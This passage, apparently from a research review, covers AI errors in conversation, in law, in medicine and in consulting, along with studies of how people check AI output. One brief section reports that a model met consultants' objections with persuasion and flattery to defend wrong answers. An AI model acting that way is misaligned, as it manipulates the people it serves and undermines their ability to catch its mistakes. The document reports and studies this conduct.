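Users also have to notice a question before they can answer it. In that earlier round, the chatbot gave long answers with questions in the middle or at the end, and only one of ten participants answered any of them directly. Others thought the questions were rhetorical. The researchers then moved the answer into a separate column so that the questions stood out, and users of the final version answered them much more often.

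Telling a model to ask questions may not work. Sayres and colleagues cite earlier research in which this instruction unexpectedly made models perform worse. Training seems more promising. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models on school maths problems with the facts divided across several messages, using the method of Laban and Hayashi.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing fact and answers only when it has enough information. Another model checks that each requested fact is both missing and necessary. This stage alone makes the model too reluctant to answer. In the second stage, one copy of the model receives the whole problem in a single message, and another receives the same problem spread over a conversation. The second copy learns to match the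 first copy's probabilities for the final answer. This doesn't require a stronger model as a teacher, because the original model already solves the problem well when it has all the facts at once.

After both stages, the models closed between 75% and 100% of the gap on maths and used up to 33% fewer tokens. With a little further training, they also recovered most of the loss on database queries and on issuing commands to software. This large improvement suggests that much of the problem is a habit of answering too soon, which training can change. But missing information is relatively easy to identify in a school maths problem, and the simulated user always supplies it eventually. With a tax problem, the client may not know the answer, and the adviser may not realise that a question is needed.

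### Memory and access to files

Another remedy is to give a model more of the context it needs without relying on the user, by keeping a record of earlier work or connecting the model to an organisation's files. A longer record can help or harm. To measure the effect of a model's own earlier replies, Li and colleagues replaced each one in a conversation with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model rewrite its final answer.

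Removing the earlier replies raised the average score by only 2.7 points, roughly a seventh of the average loss from spreading out the facts. The average gain was small because large gains and losses partly offset each other. On tasks marked right or wrong, 51% of the failures became successes, but 15% of the successes became failures. Some of these answers would have changed in any repeat run. Scores rose by 22 points on issuing software commands and fell by 13 on programming, perhaps because later code often builds on earlier code.

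Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, removing at least one reply improved the result. But replies near the end were no more likely to matter than earlier ones, so a simple rule such as deleting the most recent replies wouldn't work. A memory that carried text between sessions would have the same problem of deciding what to keep, probably on a larger scale.

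Retrieving documents also helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested several retrieval methods on questions that require combining facts from more than one source. Retrieval improved the answers, but every method did worse on average when the user revealed the question gradually. The method that did best with complete questions lost the most points when they were revealed gradually. If a search begins before the user has explained what they want, it may return material on the wrong subject, which the model then has to ignore.

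Models are getting better at operating the software where organisations keep much of their information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra updating customer records, managing calendars and drafting summaries in a user's email. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These scores measure how well a model can use the software, but not whether it will look up a fact that nobody mentioned. The agents in Surge AI's test already had the files they needed, and most of their attempts still failed.

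### Access or learning on the job?

People disagree about whether missing context is a temporary problem. Some think a model is like a capable new employee on the first morning and will do the job well once a company connects it to the right records. Others argue that experienced employees are valuable because of what they have learned from months of practice and correction. They add that much of this is never written down, and that a model whose weights don't change after each task has no obvious way to learn it.

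The evidence for the first view is strongest where the missing facts are easy to state. The models in the Oxford study nearly always named a relevant condition when they had the full scenario. Chen and colleagues' small models could already solve most of the maths problems they failed in conversation. In both cases the models had the knowledge, and the difficulty was in communicating the facts.

Results from a board game give the second view some support. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces EBR-bench, which tests whether models get better at a complex game by playing it repeatedly, and concludes that AI seems to struggle to learn from experience. A game is very different from office work, but it has the advantage that a model can't just look up how a particular company does things. Epoch's graphic design task also suggests that access to examples is sometimes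 not enough.

Some of the evidence fits neither view well. Opus and Astra received the same information about Anna's flat, and neither had worked for Anna before, but only Opus noticed the deadline. Fable 5.1 learned to make acceptable basic charts for Epoch without being trained as an Epoch employee. General improvements in models can therefore fix some failures that look like missing context, without more access or learning on the job.

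A company could separate these explanations by giving two copies of the same model identical files and correcting only one copy's work on a series of tasks over several weeks. If the corrected copy then did clearly better than the other on new tasks, that would show it could learn on the job. Epoch's October test couldn't measure this because each model had only one attempt at each task and received no help from staff.

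## Errors recorded in courts, clinics and consulting

By late November 2026, a public database listed 2,334 court cases in which someone had relied on material that AI made up. Such records show that hallucinations get past trained professionals and have real consequences. How often this happens can't be calculated from them, because nobody knows how many people use AI for such work without trouble or how many errors go unnoticed.

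### How a case gets into the database

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting cases in April 2025 after realising how little data there was on hallucinations in law, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The cases come from referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts details from decisions. For a case to be included in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a court or tribunal must have found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the other side isn't enough, though Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions where nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI.

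An error is therefore counted only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin can find the decision. Coverage is best for the United States because its court records are easier to obtain, so the large American share of the cases doesn't show that American lawyers are unusually careless.

Most of the US cases involve people representing themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells US legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted 1,492 US entries. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

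The database rarely shows which product caused the error. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, only 117 name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. In one of these, *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit warned in April 2026 that errors remain a risk even with tools from trusted legal suppliers. The Stanford audit of legal research tools had also found this risk in tests.

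The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools.

The later figures will probably rise, though. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and Robert's article on 23 November, but it listed only 117 for the fourth quarter up to then, so some of the additions were probably older decisions that Charlotin had only just found. Courts also take time to rule, and a decision in the autumn may concern a document that a lawyer wrote the previous winter with an older model.

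Charlotin doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem for the courts, because 2,334 cases is a relatively small number. That seems fair for the invented cases that courts catch, but it is less clear for errors that are harder to spot.

### A real case with a false description

A Delaware dispute over legal fees shows that such an error can survive after someone points it out. According to Vice Chancellor Lori Will's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later the defendants told the court that it contained made-up quotations and false statements of law. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the text and filed a corrected version.

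The correction removed the quotation marks but left the false statements in place. For example, the brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the principle that people who manage an organisation for others almost always have a financial stake in its success. The case is real, but it is about someone using company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle. The lawyer nevertheless told the court that the authorities were real and supported the argument.

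A quick search would have confirmed that *Perconti* exists, but only someone who opened the decision would have found the error. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in HalluHard's tests of models with web search. The tool in the Delaware case was also a search product, which Brinsa (2026) identifies as Perplexity Enterprise in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*.

The lawyer was well informed about the risks. According to Brinsa, the lawyer headed the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed training on AI ethics. The lawyer left the checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal and filed the brief without personally verifying the citations. In November the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but did not order more training, because the lawyer already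 led the firm's training.

### Other rulings and the harm they describe

In the High Court in England, a senior prosecutor relied on a case that did not exist. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, a blog post by guestposter (2026), quotes a *Guardian* report that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". If the *Guardian* is right, the prosecutor may not have set out to use AI at all, so a rule requiring lawyers to get permission before using a chatbot might not have helped.

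Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) summarises the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's search of published judgments. In one English case, a dispute between two Nigerian oil companies over $21 million, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had made up and attributed to a senior judge. In a criminal case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim statement that would make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but left the offender's four-year sentence in place.

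The Bureau's total of at least 25 cases isn't a count of hallucinations, because it includes the police case, which was a misuse of AI whether or not the statement contained anything false. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), compiled by a barrister, reached 100 in October by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones and covering the whole of the UK. The Bureau counted only cases from 2026 in England and Wales. Neither total is wrong, but they could give newspaper readers quite different impressions of the scale of the problem.

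Made-up citations don't necessarily decide a case. The plaintiffs in the Delaware dispute won, and Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. The harm to everyone else involved is more certain. Linda Kevins, a New York judge cited in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), warned that such errors waste the time and money of the court and the other side, and may damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on made-up opinions. These harms come from errors that people caught, and an error that nobody caught could have changed the result of a case without appearing in any record.

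### Consulting reports and scientific papers

No opposing lawyer checks a consulting report, so an error may come to light only if an outside expert happens to read it closely. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte Australia about A$440,000 for a 2025 review of the system that automates penalties for jobseekers on welfare. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a professor there with a book that didn't exist. It also listed other nonexistent works and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

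In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department published a corrected version that disclosed the use of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said the substance of the review had not changed. That may be true, since consultants can reach their findings first and add the references later. But a reader would have assumed the findings rested on the references, and that support is part of what a client pays for in expert advice.

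*A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of…* (Hale, 2026) describes faults in KPMG's report similar to those at Deloitte. The article also cites a warning from GPTZero that hallucinated citations are increasing, but GPTZero sells software for detecting AI text and benefits from such warnings.

Scientific papers provide better figures, because a researcher can check every reference in a large collection without waiting for anyone to complain. The audit by Yin estimates the number of invented references for 2025. If that estimate refers to the collection it checked, more than one in about 755 references from that year was invented, because the collection also covers earlier years. This rate covers all references, including those that people wrote without AI.

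The audit also found that invented references disproportionately credited men and scholars who were already prominent. A false reference with a famous name looks more believable, so it may be harder to catch. Other writers may then copy it, and future models may learn from it.

### Invention and omission in medical notes

Doctors increasingly use AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes to Alleviate the Burden of Clinical Documentation* (Tierney et al., 2024) describes one of the first large deployments, at the Permanente Medical Group in northern California. Over ten weeks, 3,442 physicians used the tool in 303,266 consultations.

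Reviewers gave a sample of 35 notes an average of 48 points out of 50 for quality, but they also found some serious errors. One doctor mentioned scheduling a prostate examination, and the note recorded that it had taken place. Another talked about problems with a patient's hands, feet and mouth, and the note recorded a diagnosis of hand, foot and mouth disease.

Both notes would look normal to another doctor reading the record later. The doctor who was in the room could easily correct them, but only by reading the draft carefully. A sample of 35 is too small to measure rare errors. If one note in 50 had a dangerous mistake, a sample that size would have about an even chance of containing none.

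In a larger experiment, reported in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes that a model wrote from consultation transcripts. They judged 1.47% of the sentences to be hallucinations and found that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts that should have influenced them.

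Of the hallucinations, 44% were classed as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 17% of the omissions. But there were far more omissions, because the transcripts were much longer than the notes. At these rates, the 450 notes had about 84 major hallucinations and 286 major omissions, so checking them only for made-up statements would have missed more than three-quarters of the major errors.

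These figures come from a controlled test, not from notes in patients' records, and they average over many versions of the software, including some that did badly. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, which makes such a tool. A hospital would need to repeat the test with its own notes, because background noise, accents and interrupted consultations could raise the error rate.

### An AI reviewer in Nairobi clinics

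Records of harm contain little about the errors that AI prevents. OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health measured these directly. Their study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), covered 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics and compared clinicians who had an AI tool with clinicians who did not.

The tool, called AI Consult, used GPT-4o to review the clinician's entries in the electronic record during the visit. It showed green for no concerns, yellow for a possible problem and red for a serious one. A clinician had to look at a red warning before continuing, but could then ignore it. The tool didn't write the diagnosis or speak to the patient.

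Independent physicians then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The 16% reduction equals about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that the reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool.

This baseline matters when comparing AI with human professionals. A tool that is often wrong can still improve care if clinicians are also often wrong, the two make different mistakes, and the clinician can tell which warnings to accept. The design helped clinicians judge the warnings, because a false one only took some of their time. A hallucination in a finished note or brief is more dangerous because it takes effect unless someone removes it.

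The study has important limits. The physicians judged written records, so part of the improvement could come from more complete notes rather than better care. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. Penda also coached its clinicians and tracked whether they acted on the warnings, so a clinic that only installed the software might see less benefit. OpenAI helped run the study, which tested its own model.

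### Why the records give no error rate

Calculating an error rate requires both the number of errors and the number of uses, and the court database gives only some of the errors. At the pace up to 10 October, it would have listed about 466 US cases involving lawyers in all of 2026, roughly 2.2 times the 2025 total. The recorded error rate per AI-assisted document fell if lawyers filed three times as many of these documents in 2026 as in 2025, but rose if they filed only 1.5 times as many.

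Surveys don't show which of these happened. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students in summer jobs at firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The survey doesn't measure how much each person used it, which could range from a single email to every brief. Detecting AI text in court documents is also difficult. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of 127,518 complaints filed in four county courts between 2020 and 2026, and the title of Stanford's article about the study calls proving AI use "another matter".

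Some errors are also more likely to be caught than others. An opposing lawyer has good reason to expose a false citation, and often has to look up the cited cases anyway. But Hicks points out that AI can also produce arguments that hurt the client. The opposing lawyer has no reason to mention those, and the client probably can't recognise them. The same applies to an overlooked exception to a deadline or a question that nobody asked. Court records therefore provide much more evidence about fabrication than about missing context.

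This means the apparent fall in cases may overstate the fall in errors. If newer tools invent fewer court decisions but still misdescribe real ones, opponents will find fewer errors, even if the total has fallen much less. Experiments on how people review AI answers help explain why they miss such errors.

Courts could measure the error rate by checking every citation in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained. To find the rate for AI-assisted filings, they would also need to know which filings used AI. The Kenyan study could report rates because its reviewers examined visits regardless of whether anything had gone wrong.

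### Sanctions and the duty to verify

American courts have mostly responded to invented citations by enforcing an existing duty. A lawyer who signs a court document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal claims or that there is a good argument for changing the law. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented and, when challenged, submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. The judge held that a fake opinion is not existing law and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

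Will applies the same principle to false descriptions of real cases. The court said that using AI to prepare court documents isn't inherently a problem as long as the lawyer checks the result, and that a lawyer can't delegate this duty to a paralegal or to software. A firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations, but here the court excused the firm because of its policy and training, even though these had not prevented the error.

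Most penalties are modest. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. Among entries with a payment, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. These sums include some legal costs as well as fines. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports a more severe case, in which a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs over false citations in three documents.

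How lawyers respond when an error is found can affect the penalty. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more open. In June the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also said that admitting the use of AI and apologising might have reduced the penalty.

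In another Delaware case, a local lawyer took responsibility for a document's errors although he or she had received it at the last minute. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that all three lawyers involved had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. Rewarding honesty is sensible, because courts depend on lawyers to correct errors that nobody else has noticed. But lawyers who admit errors can still face an inquiry. According to Choe-Groves's opinion in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc.*, a patent lawyer told the court about AI errors in a brief, and the court still ordered the lawyer to explain why it should not impose sanctions.

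It is hard to tell whether sanctions reduce errors. The number of cases involving lawyers kept growing for years after *Mata*, despite wide publicity, and Charlotin attributes the recent fall mainly to technology. The records can't show whether there would have been many more cases without sanctions.

### Rules on disclosure and certification

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* required a litigant whose motion had cited false authorities to certify any use of AI. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on the firm in *Lnu*. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring certification from everyone who files there but decided against it.

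Disclosing AI use alerts the judge and the other side to check a document, though it doesn't make the document more accurate. It might also help researchers find out how many filings involve AI. But AI is now part of search engines and word processors, so nearly everyone may end up disclosing it, and some people won't know they have used it. The English prosecutor's citation is an example, if it came from an internet search.

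A duty to verify addresses the error itself, but its wording matters. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes a change to one state's court rules requiring verification that the legal authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could read this as requiring only a real case with the correct name, date and page number, in which case the *Perconti* citation might pass. A clearer rule would require the person signing to have read the cited passage and confirmed that it supports the statement.

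### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

Court sanctions fall on the person who used the AI, but a regional court in Munich has also held a provider responsible for what its AI wrote (LG München I, 2026). The judgment of 28 May 2026 concerned the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Two publishing companies complained about summaries that appeared when someone searched for the name of one of them with the German word for a scam, which Google's own software had suggested adding.

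The summaries began with "Yes", followed by claims that there were signs of fraud or that the publisher was known for dubious practices. They connected the publishers to unrelated businesses and described how the supposed scam worked. None of the linked pages made that connection. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it did not mention the publishers.

Under earlier German rulings, a search engine is generally liable for other people's web pages only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should apply to its summary. The court disagreed because the summary used its own words and structure and contained claims found in none of the sources. Google could also have compared the summary with the linked pages, even though it can't check the truth of everything on the web. The court found that Google had not made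 this comparison even after the publishers complained in February.

Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a false statement doesn't become lawful because readers could disprove it with further research. The summary was self-contained and gave no sign of being unreliable, so readers had little reason to check. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. That reasoning is relevant to any product whose supplier advertises time savings but tells customers to verify everything.

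The court issued an interim order barring Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It did not award damages. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported in June that Google would appeal.

A few days later, on 1 June, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). It held that users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites and that the search company only supplies the technical framework. The rulings differ partly because the Berlin case was about whether a summary counts as the company's own commercial communication, while the Munich case was about false accusations. But the courts also disagree about how an ordinary user understands an AI summary, and a higher court may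 have to settle that.

If other courts follow the Munich ruling, providers will have a stronger reason to check summaries against their sources automatically, which current checkers can do fairly well but not perfectly. The ruling protects only businesses that a summary describes falsely and gives no remedy to people who rely on a false summary. A lawyer who copies one into a court document remains responsible for it.

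## How professionals rely on and check AI answers

Courts expect lawyers to check what AI writes for them, and most organisations also depend on human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the output. In experiments, reviewers catch some errors but miss many others, often while feeling sure of the result. Whether a tool is worth using therefore depends on both its accuracy and how easily people can check its output.

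### How well readers judge an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' computed confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. They recruited 301 US adults, most of whom were not experts in the subjects tested. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

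Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.59 to 0.60 at separating the two, where 0.5 is chance. The models' computed confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so it contained useful information about accuracy that the explanations didn't convey.

On the exam questions, readers also thought the models were more accurate than they actually were. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to a more reliable chatbot would naturally guess too high, so the overestimate might be smaller for everyday questions.

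In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure" and more if it began with "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, even though these didn't help them judge the answers. Separation was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and confidence level. A detailed memo may therefore seem more reliable than a short one just because it is longer.

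The researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's computed confidence. Readers judged these answers better, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. When readers rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right 39% of the time. A warning helps only if the reader can find a better answer, which a professional with access to the sources usually can.

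### The effect of "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, tested how hedged AI answers affect people who can look things up. They asked 404 US online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups also saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023 and presented as coming from an AI search engine. Four of the eight answers were right. In two of these groups, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, either personal ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but").

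| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedging | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI answers, half with personal doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI (agreement by coincidence) | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

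When the AI expressed doubt in personal terms, participants' agreement with it fell by six percentage points and their accuracy rose by nine. Doubt expressed in impersonal terms had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The group without AI did best, probably because participants drew on their own internet searches for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw AI answers with no expression of doubt.

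The researchers added the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Even when a wrong answer had no hedge, the group that saw hedges expressing personal doubt got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that saw no hedges. Seeing some doubt apparently made people more careful overall. Hedges that marked the doubtful answers should help more, but to place them correctly, a model would need to be good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

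The AI in this experiment was far less accurate than current products. If people reacted to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment, those who saw unhedged answers would do better than those without AI once the AI was right about 75% of the time. For people who saw answers expressing personal doubt, the threshold would be about 58%. But these people were also less willing to use the system again, which supports Xing's view that customers prefer confident answers.

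### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians took part in summer 2025, all with 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

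Physicians offered ChatGPT advice without planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice had errors planted in three of six cases. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the second group got the other three right only about 62% of the time. Some of those correct diagnoses may have come from physicians who never saw the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

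The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* provides that comparison for errors that an AI made by itself. Physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they saw its suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they couldn't see it. The difference could be due to chance. Some cases are hard, so researchers who count only agreement with wrong advice will attribute to the AI mistakes that doctors would have made anyway.

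Experience seems to help professionals resist wrong AI advice, though studies disagree about how much. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Inexperienced radiologists got about 80% right when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. By contrast, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more. A review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

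A visible warning can help even doctors who have AI training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

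The traffic light may work less well in a clinic. Researchers usually plant errors that a competent reader can recognise, and three other models can probably recognise them too. A model's own error may come from an outdated guideline or a common misconception, and the other models may make the same error.

Both trials used models much less capable than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. This matters less here than in a test of accuracy, because the researchers chose the errors. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but the trials can't show whether doctors would catch the remaining ones.

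### Checks by programmers and consultants

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects, which caused no visible failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes an experiment in which consultants made similar mistakes. Researchers chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but the model handled badly. Consultants who used the model finished faster than those who didn't, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

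Challenging the model is a poor substitute for checking a source. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose a model's mistakes. The more they objected, the more the model used persuasion, including flattery, to defend its answer.

### Medical students revising AI drafts

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, a Yale study published in May 2026, tested a different way of working, in which people formed their own view before they saw the AI's. All 104 first-year medical students interviewed and examined an actor playing a patient, then wrote a clinical note. After submitting it, 47 volunteers received a second note, produced from the recording by software from the company Abridge, which they could use to revise their own. Senior students scored both versions without knowing which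 was which.

Scores hardly changed on nine of the ten parts of the note. They fell on the chief complaint, which states why the patient came and how long the problem has lasted. Fully acceptable entries dropped from 21 to 16, and unacceptable ones rose from three to seven. Only eight of the 47 AI notes gave the duration there, so some students had apparently shortened their own entries to match the draft and removed the duration they had already included.

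One change of this size among the ten parts compared could easily be chance, but the missing durations make a real effect plausible. Nine of the 12 weakest students improved, but it is also hard to conclude much from this, because eight of the 12 strongest got worse and some movement towards the middle is normal when people do a task twice.

The researchers think the students may have been protected because they wrote their own notes first. Doctors who use such software normally start from the AI's draft, so they would have to notice an omission without their own notes for comparison. The study had no group that started from the draft, so it provides little evidence about the usual practice.

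### When checking pays

Suppose a report takes 100 minutes to write by hand, and 4% of reports written that way contain a serious error. An AI tool produces a draft in 20 minutes, but 20% of its drafts contain a serious error. A reviewer spends 40 minutes, half the time saved, checking and correcting each draft and catches 44% of the errors.

The catch rate comes from *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. The experts caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, and they wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ratings. Catch rates in law or medicine could be quite different. The other figures in the example are assumptions.

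At these rates, about 11 in every 100 checked drafts still contain a serious error. The table adds the minutes spent on each report to the average loss from the errors that remain. The last row assumes a tool that displays the supporting passage beside each claim, which lets a reviewer catch 80% of the errors in only ten minutes.

| Way of working | Reports with an error | Total minutes if a missed error costs 2 hours | If it costs 8 hours | If it costs 40 hours |
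|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4% | 105 | 119 | 196 |
| AI draft, no check | 20% | 44 | 116 | 500 |
| AI draft, 40-minute check | 11.2% | 73 | 114 | 329 |
| AI draft, 10-minute check with sources shown | 4% | 35 | 49 | 126 |

The 40-minute check is the best of the first three options only when a missed error loses between about 7.6 and 9.3 hours. If the loss is smaller, the check takes more time than it saves, and if it is larger, writing the report by hand takes less time overall.

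Lijo calls the upper limit the break-even defect cost, which is the time saved per report divided by the increase in errors per report, here 40 minutes / (0.112 − 0.04), or 556 minutes. A firm can use it without agreeing on a general value for mistakes, because it only has to decide whether one of its own errors would be worse than losing 556 minutes. An error in a brief that could lose a case would probably be much worse.

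Claims about time savings often leave out the time spent checking. OpenAI announced that models could do the tasks in GDPval about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that in OpenAI's own paper, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster when an expert reviewed the output and redid what failed. Review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times, even if every output were perfect.

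Drafts that miss the point also take time to fix. Dartmouth researchers compared AI replies with doctors' own replies in 146,000 conversations with patients. *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (Shryock) reports that the drafts often created more editing work than they saved. Patient Care Online (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman on acid reflux medication who reported persistent nausea. The AI suggested changes to her diet, while her doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. An automatic citation checker would not have caught this, because the problem was a missing question.

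A tool that indicates which outputs need checking can also save time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's outputs but 29.6% of the second's, probably because the second system gave better signals of which outputs to distrust.

### Vigilance as errors become rarer

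As a model improves, a sensible reviewer spends less time checking it. Lijo models this by assuming that a reviewer needs an average of κ minutes to find an error that is present, so the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

If a missed error wastes c minutes, a found error takes R minutes to repair, and an error takes κ minutes of checking to find on average, then another minute of checking is worthwhile only while the chance that an error remains is above κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, the threshold is 0.85%.

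If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should check each one for about 12 minutes. If 1% do, less than a minute is enough. In both cases, 0.85% of the drafts still contain an error after review, so the better model saves time without improving the finished work. Quality improves only when the model's error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point the reviewer should stop checking.

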